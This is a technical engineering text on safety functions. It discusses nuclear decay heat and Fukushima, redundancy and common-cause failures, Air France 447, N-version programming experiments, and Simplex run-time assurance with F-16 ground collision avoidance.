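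Other published figures for the first day are higher than those in the table. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives about 7% immediately after shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Touran (2011) gives 6–7% initially and below 1% within a day. Doubling the heat roughly halves the coping time, so an engineer sizing a real tank needs a better method. The American Nuclear Society's standard, described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Decay Heat*, adds up 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes and accounts for the reactor's power history.

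### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake tripped the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. According to the technical report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the first stage worked as intended. The control rods went in, the emergency diesel generators started because the earthquake had cut the power lines to the site, and the cooling systems ran.

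About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami with a run-up height of 14–15 metres came over sea defences meant for at most 5.5 metres. It flooded generators, switchgear and the seawater pumps that carried heat away. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, which runs large pumps, a condition called a station blackout. Batteries can still supply direct current to valves and instruments during a blackout, but the flood disabled that supply too in Units 1, 2 and 4 within 10–15 minutes.

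Fukushima Daiichi had provisions to withstand a blackout for eight hours; other nuclear plants allow for 4 to 72 hours. The blackout lasted nine days at Units 1 and 2. At Unit 3 it lasted 14 days according to the IAEA, or about 11 according to the timeline in the US National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014).

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which takes steam from the reactor, condenses it in tubes submerged in tanks of water, and returns the water by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours of cooling. The condenser cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators, following procedure, had been switching it on and off to avoid stressing the vessel. They had just switched it off when the wave arrived. Without power, they could not see the valve positions or open the valves from the control room.

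Some indicator lamps came back about two and a half hours later, and the operators tried the valves again. The condenser had enough water for eight hours, but they could not restart it. Fire engines could supply water only when reactor pressure was below about 0.8 MPa, and it was still near 7 MPa. The National Research Council estimates that core damage began between four and seven hours after the earthquake.

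Unit 2 had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. Engineers designed it to run for at least four hours, and it ran for about 70. For the first 11 hours of the blackout, the operators did not know whether it was working. They assumed it was not, and the government ordered an evacuation within three kilometres of the site. The pump failed on 14 March. The crew then had to lower the reactor's pressure before fire engines could inject seawater. Injection began about seven hours after the crew recognised the failure. The core was damaged between 75 and 85 hours after the earthquake.

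Unit 3 still had battery power because the flood had missed its direct-current supply, according to the Government of Japan. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, says the crew cut all non-essential loads to make the batteries last. A steam-driven pump cooled the core for about 20 hours. About an hour after it stopped, an emergency pump took over.

After another 14 hours, the operators feared that the emergency pump's turbine would break and release radioactive steam. They switched the pump off, planning to open relief valves and inject water with a diesel-driven fire pump. The reactor's pressure was already low enough for the fire pump, so they expected no interruption. But the relief valves did not open, and the pressure soon rose too high for the fire pump to inject water. The crew tried for about 45 minutes to restart the emergency pump but failed.

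The core had no cooling for about seven hours. The National Research Council estimates that the batteries ran out about 36 hours after the earthquake, almost exactly when the operators attempted the switch. Flat batteries probably explain the stuck valves, and the pressure fell while the crew was trying to open one with car batteries. It would have been safer to open a relief valve and confirm that water was entering the reactor before stopping the emergency pump. Some battery charge also needed to be kept for that valve, because the next stage depended on it.

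TEPCO's *Accident Review* attributes the loss of direct current both to flooding and to batteries running down, which call for different remedies. Larger batteries in the same basement would not have saved Unit 1, which needed equipment above the water. Units 2 and 3 stayed cool well beyond their planned coping times, but the move to the next stage then failed.

A generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and stood on higher ground. The crew connected it to Unit 5, and both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March. The crew also had more time because neither reactor was running when the earthquake struck and their fuel gave off less heat.

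### What the rules assumed about power cuts

According to the IAEA, engineers set a plant's coping time mainly by estimating how long it will take to restore power. A coping time of eight hours is enough only if that estimate is right. Japan's 1990 design guideline, which was still in force when the 2011 tsunami struck, required no measures against a long loss of power. *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (Japan Times, 2011) reports that the people who wrote the guideline had assumed quick repairs or sufficient backup power.

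The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) describes how that assumption survived a review. In October 1992 the secretariat of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked the power companies to explain in writing why they need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes, instead of testing the assumption itself. TEPCO replied that the plants would be sufficiently safe as long as staff controlled them properly, and that emergency power supplies were reliable.

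The United States introduced a station blackout rule and an accompanying regulatory guide in 1988, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The rule required plants to show that they could cope with a blackout for a limited period. In March 2012, after Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued order EA-12-049, which divides the response into three phases. Staff first rely on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and finally on equipment from elsewhere that can sustain cooling indefinitely. The commission made these requirements a permanent regulation in 2019. Japan's new regulator also introduced standards in 2013 that require plants to prepare for a prolonged blackout.

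Under the American order, each phase has to last until the next is ready, and the plan does not rely on anyone restoring mains power within a set number of hours. It still depends on roads, trained crews and connections that fit. At Fukushima, debris hid the fire-engine connection to Unit 1, and radiation repeatedly drove workers away.

### Passive cooling

Passive cooling is meant to avoid this dependence on pumps and generators. Steam rises, cold water sinks, and water flows down from a high tank, all without a motor. Using these effects can remove many of the stage's dependencies at once, and with them many ways for it to fail.

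The AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, uses this approach. It is designed to keep itself cool for 72 hours after an accident without alternating current or operator action. A tank on top of the building releases water over the steel shell around the reactor, and evaporation and rising air carry the heat away. After three days, someone has to refill the tank or provide another supply of water.

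Three days is nine times the eight hours available to the condenser at Unit 1, but cooling a reactor of the same power for that long takes only about five times as much water, because decay heat falls. Passive cooling makes the next stage easier as well as postponing it, because after three days a small pump or a fire engine can supply the 15 tonnes an hour that the hypothetical 3,000 MW reactor still boils away.

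It is not a passive safe state as this guide defines it, because it lasts only as long as the water does. A small reactor in a large pool can come closer. If its heat output falls far enough before the pool boils dry, the surrounding air can remove the remaining heat and nobody has to refill the pool.

Unit 1 also shows that a passive system can have active parts. Gravity moved water through the condenser only when certain valves were open. Some of these valves closed automatically when their control system lost power, to seal off a possible broken pipe. Investigators could not establish their position after the flood. Anyone judging a claim of passive cooling should ask which valves have to move, which way they go without power, and what could make an operator close them.

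### Safe states that conflict

The condenser valves served two conflicting safety functions, because they had to close if a pipe broke but stay open if the reactor lost its other cooling. Two machines can conflict in a similar way, even when each reaches a state that is safe on its own. IEC 61511 requires the specification to define "any individually safe process states which, when occurring concurrently, create a separate hazard". The standard's examples are an overloaded emergency storage tank and several units venting to one flare.

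A flare is a tall pipe that burns the gas a plant has to release. Suppose six units share a flare that can handle 150 tonnes of gas an hour, and each unit vents 50 tonnes an hour when it trips. Any three can vent together safely. A power cut across the site trips all six and sends 300 tonnes an hour towards the flare. Pressure builds in the shared pipe and resists the flow from every vessel, so a vessel that would have vented safely on its own may burst.

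Engineers can easily miss this because they usually specify each safety function for one unit and one hazard. All six specifications may be correct, yet a power cut causes four trips at once, which would almost never happen if the trips were independent. The analyst therefore needs to list the state that every unit would enter after each shared cause, such as a loss of power, cooling water or compressed air. The same question arises when many driverless vehicles stop at once.

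The crews at Fukushima faced several such conflicts. Opening Unit 2's relief valves lowered the pressure in the reactor but sent steam into the containment, the sealed structure around it, where the pressure was already a concern. Units 1 and 3 drew seawater from the same pit. When the pit ran low on 14 March, the crew kept the remaining water for Unit 3, and Unit 1 received none for 18 hours. An explosion at Unit 3 later that morning damaged the hoses and fire engines at the pit. Afterwards, the crew found that a valve on the vent line they had prepared for Unit 2 was closed, and they could not reopen it.

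A larger flare is the simplest solution to the gas problem and needs no coordination during an emergency. Where that costs too much, the units that can hold on backup cooling can wait while the others vent. In the example, three units would have to wait until the first three had finished. Each waiting unit therefore needs backup cooling that survives the same power cut and gives it a coping time longer than the delay. The specifier also has to decide what a waiting unit should do if its cooling fails before its turn.

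## Building a safety function that has to keep running

A unit waiting to use the flare needs backup cooling for the whole wait. A shut-off valve only has to close, but a cooling pump has to start and then run for hours, and it can fail at any point. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, uses the IEC's definition of reliability as the ability of a function to perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". That interval is a few seconds for the valve, but for the pump, engineers first have to work out how long the vessel will need cooling.

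### Low-demand and continuous functions

The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 have separate limits for functions used rarely and those used often, and Lundteigen puts the boundary at one demand a year. Functions below it are low-demand, and the limits apply to their average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For high-demand functions, and for continuous ones that run as part of normal operation, the limits apply to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

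| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. With one demand a year, a low-demand function with a PFD of 0.01 lets through about one hazardous event every 100 years. A continuous function with a PFH of 10⁻⁶ fails dangerously about once every 114 years.

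A shut-off valve can stay stuck for months without harming anyone if a test finds the fault before the next demand. When a continuous function fails, the process immediately starts moving towards the accident. In the vessel at 400 K, the crew would have about 44 minutes to act.

Emergency cooling has features of both modes because it may start only once in several years but then has to run for a day. A low-demand rating that covers only the start is little evidence that the pump will still be running in its twentieth hour. Engineers therefore calculate the probability that the cooling fails at any point from the start command until the vessel no longer needs it.

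### Two pumps and what they share

Suppose, with assumed figures, that a cooling pump fails to start with probability *q* = 0.003. Once running, it fails at a constant rate of λ = 0.0001 per hour, and the mission lasts *t* = 24 hours. The probability that it fails during the mission is:

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−λt)) ≈ q + λt

This gives 0.003 for failures to start plus 0.0024 for failures while running, or about 0.0054. Over 72 hours, the running failures would add about 0.0072, more than the failures to start. A monthly test that starts the pump and stops it after a minute would reveal little about those running failures.

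The formula also assumes that the pump does not wear out. For equipment that cannot be repaired during its mission, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* gives the average failure rate over a mission of length τ as λ^α τ^(α−1), where α describes how the equipment ages. If α is 1, the rate is λ. If α is 2, doubling the mission length doubles the average hourly rate and so roughly quadruples the probability of failure.

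Adding a second pump reduces the risk of losing cooling. If either pump can cool the vessel alone and the two fail independently, the probability of losing both is 0.0054 squared, or about 0.00003. But some events can disable both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room or the wrong lubricant in both. Engineers call these common-cause failures and often represent them by a factor β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate.

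The table assumes a β of 5% and compares several arrangements. The first three rows leave out the power supply.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Probability of losing cooling within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.003 + 0.0024 | 0.0054 |
| Two independent pumps | 0.0054² | 0.00003 |
| Two pumps, with 5% of failures affecting both | 0.00003 + 0.05 × 0.0054 | 0.0003 |
| The same two pumps on one power supply that fails with probability 0.001 | 0.0003 + 0.001 | 0.0013 |
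| Three pumps on that supply, with 5% of failures affecting all three | 0.0003 + 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| Two pumps, each on its own independent supply | 0.0003 + a small remainder | 0.0003 |

When shared causes of failure are included, the second pump makes loss of cooling only about five times less likely than with one pump on the same supply, compared with nearly 190 times when those causes are left out. A third pump barely reduces the risk further, but giving the second pump a separate power supply cuts the remaining risk to about a quarter.

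The same thing happens with sensors and controllers. For three channels of which any one is enough, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give this formula:

PFD = (λτ)³ / 4 + C β λτ / 2

In this formula, λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, τ is the time between tests, and C is a correction for the number of channels. With assumed values of 0.01 for λτ, 0.05 for β and 0.5 for C, the first term is 0.00000025 and the second is 0.000125. Common causes therefore account for nearly all the risk. Their contribution depends on β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare.

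*Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, separates root causes from coupling factors, which helps a designer find remedies. If dirt in the oil stops two pumps, the dirt is the root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever brought it to both, perhaps a shared oil drum or a technician who serviced them on the same afternoon. Filtering the oil tackles the root cause, and servicing the pumps on different days weakens the coupling.

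Unlike a spring-closed valve, a pump needs electricity for as long as it runs. It may also need compressed air to hold a valve open, water to cool its bearings and software to set its speed, and the calculation should include all of these. The designer has to trace each supply back until the two pumps share nothing or the part they share is dependable enough. The air-cooled generator at Fukushima, for example, did not depend on the flooded seawater pumps.

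### Responding to a fault without stopping

Factory safety systems usually stop the machine as soon as they detect a fault in themselves. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, rules out removing the energy where its loss would create a hazard, such as the release of a clamped tool. It also proposes an alternative to the immediate stop for machines with two safety channels.

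When diagnostics find a fault in one channel, a "decision-maker" evaluates it. This logic must be at least as dependable as the safety function. If a random component failure has disabled one channel, the machine can keep running on the other for a limited time, which ZVEI puts at up to a week for current systems. If the fault might have a common cause, the machine stops, because the second channel could fail in the same way. ZVEI warns against extending the time limit merely because a calculation of random failures shows little added risk, since it leaves out common causes.

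When the time runs out or a second fault appears, the decision-maker orders the safe state, which for most of these machines is a standstill. For the reactor vessel, the specifier has to define a different action, such as dumping the batch. A suspected common-cause fault in the vessel is a reason to begin the next stage early, while one pump still works.

### Voting and repair time

When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. This is enough if the function can safely stop. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs on two different processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects itself, which is acceptable because the crew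 can still fly and land safely without it.

A function that has to continue usually needs three channels, so that two can outvote one. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³. If *p* is 0.01, this is about 0.0003.

For measurements, designers often use the median of the three values. Suppose three airspeed readings are 97, 272 and 273 knots. The median is 272, and it would be the same however low the faulty reading was. But if ice blocks two probes and the readings are 97, 98 and 272, the median is 98. Voting relies on the majority being right, so the system may then reject the only correct reading.

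Repair matters more than it appears from the formula, because *p* grows with time. If each channel fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and nobody repairs it, it has a 50% chance of having failed by about 6,900 hours, or nine and a half months. After that, the voting system is more likely to have failed than a single channel, because it needs two working channels.

Prompt repair prevents this. If a repair takes *r* hours, two independent faults overlap at a rate of about 6λ²r per hour. This rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷ with a ten-hour repair, in the SIL 2 range, and 6 × 10⁻⁶ with a hundred-hour repair, in the SIL 1 range. But if 5% of failures affect all the channels, these common-cause failures alone add 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which keeps the function at SIL 1 even with a ten-hour repair.

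The repair period is risky because only two channels remain, and neither can outvote the other. Lundteigen and Rausand estimate the added risk by multiplying the probability that one channel has failed by the probability that the remaining channels contain a hidden fault. A crew can reduce the second probability by testing the remaining channels before starting the repair.

### How an Airbus A330 loses functions in steps

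Flight control has to work continuously throughout a flight. Certification rules in the United States and Europe require any failure condition that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally take to mean less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. This corresponds to the most demanding end of SIL 4. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers cannot demonstrate the figure by testing and have to calculate it from component failure rates. The result is only as accurate as their assumptions about whether the failures are independent.

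For normal control, the Airbus A330 has no mechanical link between the pilot's sidestick and most of its control surfaces. Three primary and two secondary computers turn stick movements into surface positions. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the rules these computers follow, known as control laws.

| Control law | What the stick commands | What limits the pilot |
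|---|---|---|
| Normal | The aircraft's load factor (g-force) and rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | Fewer limits; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor, but ailerons and spoilers directly | Fewer limits; stall warning |
| Direct | The control surfaces directly | No limits; stall warning |

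The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft below that angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. To do this, they need reliable measurements, including airspeed.

The primary computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. If one differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law. They also make this change if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which guards against several probes failing together.

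The A330 is fail-degraded in these cases, since the pilots can still control the aircraft but with less help, and every step down gives them more work. The design drops the protections that depend on doubtful data and keeps the functions that don't need that data. If the computers enforced limits based on a false airspeed, they could force a healthy aircraft into a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Air France 447

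On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law.

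The flight recorder stored two of the three displayed airspeeds, and both became wrong within moments. The left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Ice crystals can reach all the probes at once, so the three measurements shared a common cause of failure. If each probe instead iced up independently for one hour in every thousand, all three would be blocked together for one hour in a billion, and the design would meet the conventional target.

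The aircraft could still fly normally. The BEA notes that such blockages generally last one or two minutes, and the left display was correct again after 29 seconds. The pilots quickly noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, and one mentioned it 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But the copilot who was flying had already begun to pull the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed towards 38,000 feet.

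At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. In normal law, the computers would have stopped the angle of attack from reaching the stall, but they were in alternate law and could only warn him.

The warning then became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped shortly after the captain returned, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. The measured airspeeds had fallen below 60 knots, and below that speed the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning to avoid false alarms. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right direction, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

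BEA attributes the accident to a sequence that includes the inconsistent airspeeds, the copilot's control inputs, and the crew's failure to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed or to recognise the stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news article on the findings, reports that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle doubtful airspeed. However, BEA's training records list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for each copilot in the 2008–2009 season. They probably lacked practice in applying the procedure under the conditions they met.

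The design, as well as the crew's errors, contributed to the loss of Air France 447. The computers correctly rejected the airspeed readings, but the design relied on two surprised people to become the next safety channel within seconds. When a specification hands control to people, it should include the same four entries for that stage as for any other: what they must know when they take over, how long they have, what instruments and skills they depend on, and how they can return to automatic control. Air France 447 was weak on the first three. The crew had no direct display of the angle of attack, and the warning that depended on it stopped when they most needed it.

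### Software faults and the case for diversity

Redundant computers protect against a failed circuit but not against a mistake in the program they all run. Given the same input, identical programs produce the same wrong output, so voting does not detect the error. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical wear tends to affect components independently but software design faults may not, so redundancy will not necessarily work as well for software as it does for hardware. According to the abstract, the benefit depends on how independent the failures are.

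The usual response is to use different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters hoped companies could use cheaper, less reliable programs and get the required reliability from the vote.

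Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

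Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

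The shared mistakes were mostly misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Programmers at both universities made these mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suspect that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

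Their published counts also show how far diversity can still reduce failures. On average, one program failed on about 702 tests in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. This resembles a β of 2% in the pump example. A vote among three randomly chosen programs would have lacked a correct majority on about 37 tests in a million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than one program's, but it would have been about 650 times lower if the programs had failed independently.

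Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique never works. They had studied one problem, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. They still advised against using the technique where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of these passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language or the coding agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest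 circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, their own expected count implies an average of about 0.3 if the failures had been independent. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared the same mistake.

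Both experiments support using different programs, provided that nobody multiplies their failure probabilities as if they were independent. They also suggest that using different programmers and languages is not enough by itself to make the programs different. Knight and Leveson recommend looking for failures that could affect every channel and changing the design to prevent them, as hardware designers do. For the vessel, one channel could act on temperature and another on pressure, so that a mistake in interpreting one measurement would not disable both.

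The second channel can also do a simpler job. A program that only has to keep the process safe is shorter and easier to verify than one that runs the whole plant, so it is less likely to contain the same mistakes. This helps only if the system can switch to it in time.

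## Handing control to a simpler backup controller

The Boeing 777's main flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, the 777 also runs a simpler second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and others turned this idea into a general design, the Simplex architecture. The process is normally run by a main controller that doesn't have to be proven safe. The simpler, verified program is the backup controller. A monitor checks what the main controller is about to do and selects which of the two acts. Engineers call this and related designs run-time assurance, because part of the safety check happens while the system is running.

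The main controller can be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers can change this controller without repeating the safety verification.

### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the system reaches a safety limit, while it is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brake can stop in time.

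The definition needs a few symbols. The state *x* covers everything that matters about the system, such as position, speed and fuel. *A* is the set of allowed states, and *B* is an end set inside *A* in which the backup can keep the system once it arrives. φ(*i*; *x*) is the state after *i* time steps if the backup takes over at *x*. The state *x* belongs to the recoverable set *R* if:

φ(i; x) ∈ A for every i from 0 to N − 1, and φ(N; x) ∈ B

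From every state that the main controller's plan can reach, the backup must have a path that stays within the limits and ends, after *N* steps, in a set of states where the process can remain.

The monitor repeats the same routine at each time step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce one step later.
3. Starting from that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup controller for *N* steps.
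4. If the simulated path stays in *A* and ends in *B*, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. An accepted command leads to a state that the monitor has just checked. After a rejected command, the backup moves the system one step along a path that the previous check found safe. This assumes that the prediction is accurate and the switch is immediate. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the time between checks. Engineers calculate how far the state could move in one time step and shrink the recoverable set by that margin. The system then switches to the backup at the smaller boundary.

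The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control as soon as the system is inside the boundary, the main controller may immediately push it out again, making the two controllers alternate many times a second. This chattering wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the main controller resume only when the system is both safe and stable. Other designs wait for a fixed time or for a person to approve the return. Another approach replaces the switch with a filter that finds the safe command closest to the main controller's command. This makes the corrections smoother but usually takes more computation.

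ASTM, an American standards organisation, publishes F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe its first version as based on Simplex, and say that the second makes it possible to use filters. The standard allows several backup functions, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict, just as chemical units sharing a flare can. An aircraft that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid a hill by climbing into forbidden airspace. A single function that takes both limits into account could search for a manoeuvre that stays within both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a function costs much more to develop.

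### An end set that keeps moving

The definition requires only that the backup can keep the system in the end set, so the system does not have to stop. For a ground vehicle or a helicopter, the set can consist of places where the vehicle can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can follow a safe orbit.

Hobbs and colleagues analyse a spacecraft that must stay at least 500 metres from another. On certain paths it drifts around its neighbour in an ellipse without using its engine, taking about 102 minutes per lap with their figures. This is almost a passive safe state, but even a very slight disturbance can push the spacecraft off its path, so in practice it still needs a controller to bring it back.

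A small drone that cannot hover makes a simpler example, with assumed figures. It flies at 30 m/s, and its backup controller banks it to 30 degrees and holds it in a level circle. The radius of the circle is:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here *v* is the airspeed, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and θ is the bank angle. The turn radius is about 159 m. If the monitor and the controls take 0.5 seconds to react, the drone flies another 15 m before it starts to turn, so it needs 174 m of clear air ahead and 318 m on the side it turns towards. These distances are for a drone that reaches full bank instantly. If rolling into the turn takes a second, the specifier can add another 30 m ahead to be safe.

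A steeper bank makes the turn tighter. At 45 degrees the radius is only 92 m, but the wing has to produce 41% more lift than in level flight, compared with 15% more at 30 degrees. This brings the drone closer to a stall.

Wind matters more, because a drone that holds a constant bank in a steady 10 m/s wind drifts about 330 m downwind on each 33-second lap. To circle over the same place, it has to vary its bank, and the circle needs a radius of about 282 m to keep the bank within 30 degrees. Near a hillside, a monitor that used the still-air radius could approve a circle that would take the drone into the hill.

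The remaining fuel determines the coping time. If two litres remain and the engine burns 1.5 litres an hour, the drone can circle for 80 minutes. If flying to the landing site and landing takes 20 minutes, and the specifier adds a 10-minute margin, the drone has to leave the circle by minute 50, after about 90 laps.

The circle is therefore not strictly an end set, because the drone cannot stay there indefinitely. The specifier can treat it as one stage and make the landing site the end set. The state must then include fuel, and the recoverable set shrinks as the engine burns it. With 80 minutes of fuel and a 10-minute margin, any place more than 70 minutes' flight from the landing site is outside the set, even if the air around it is clear.

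### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

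Here the human pilot is the main controller. The system continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a set buffer of the ground, the backup takes over. On the F-16, the backup's only manoeuvre is to roll to wings level and pull up at 5 g. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted this one partly because it matched their training.

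A common objection to run-time assurance is that a cautious monitor will interfere too often. Because of this concern, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they count an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground. Pilots can choose smaller buffers for low flying, which give less protection. The system takes control so late that it can tolerate only small errors in the map or the navigation, and the developers had to make both accurate enough.

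The US Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and the 98% is a claim about its capability. The saves are better evidence, but they cannot be used to calculate an intervention rate without the flying hours and the number of unnecessary activations. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

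Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot then has to fly it again. This works because most pilots who faint in a hard turn wake up soon after the turn ends. In two saves in January and July 2020, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, and Popular Science reports that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

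The backup itself can fail, as an accident on 6 May 2023 shows. An F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off from Osan in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems began to fail in less than 30 seconds, including the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS. The pilot was in thick cloud, where he most needed his instruments. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Air Force Times, 2024) reports that he ejected safely and that the crash destroyed the aircraft, which was worth nearly $30 million.

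Separate power for Auto GCAS would not have been enough. False navigation data could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it disengage when a supporting system fails. The loss of navigation therefore endangered the pilot and disabled the backup at the same time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states the general rule that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the monitor run correctly in every control cycle. They need the same protection against shared causes of failure as redundant pumps do.

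### Backups for learned controllers

Working out the recoverable set is often the hardest part of the design. Engineers can map the whole set in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether a state lies inside it. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods for this do not generally scale to complex systems with many variables. The sets they produce can also be much smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

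The monitor can do without the map by simulating the backup controller from one state at a time, as in the four steps above. The computation then has to happen during operation, when computing time is short. The result also depends on the simulation, where small errors in the model or the sensors matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

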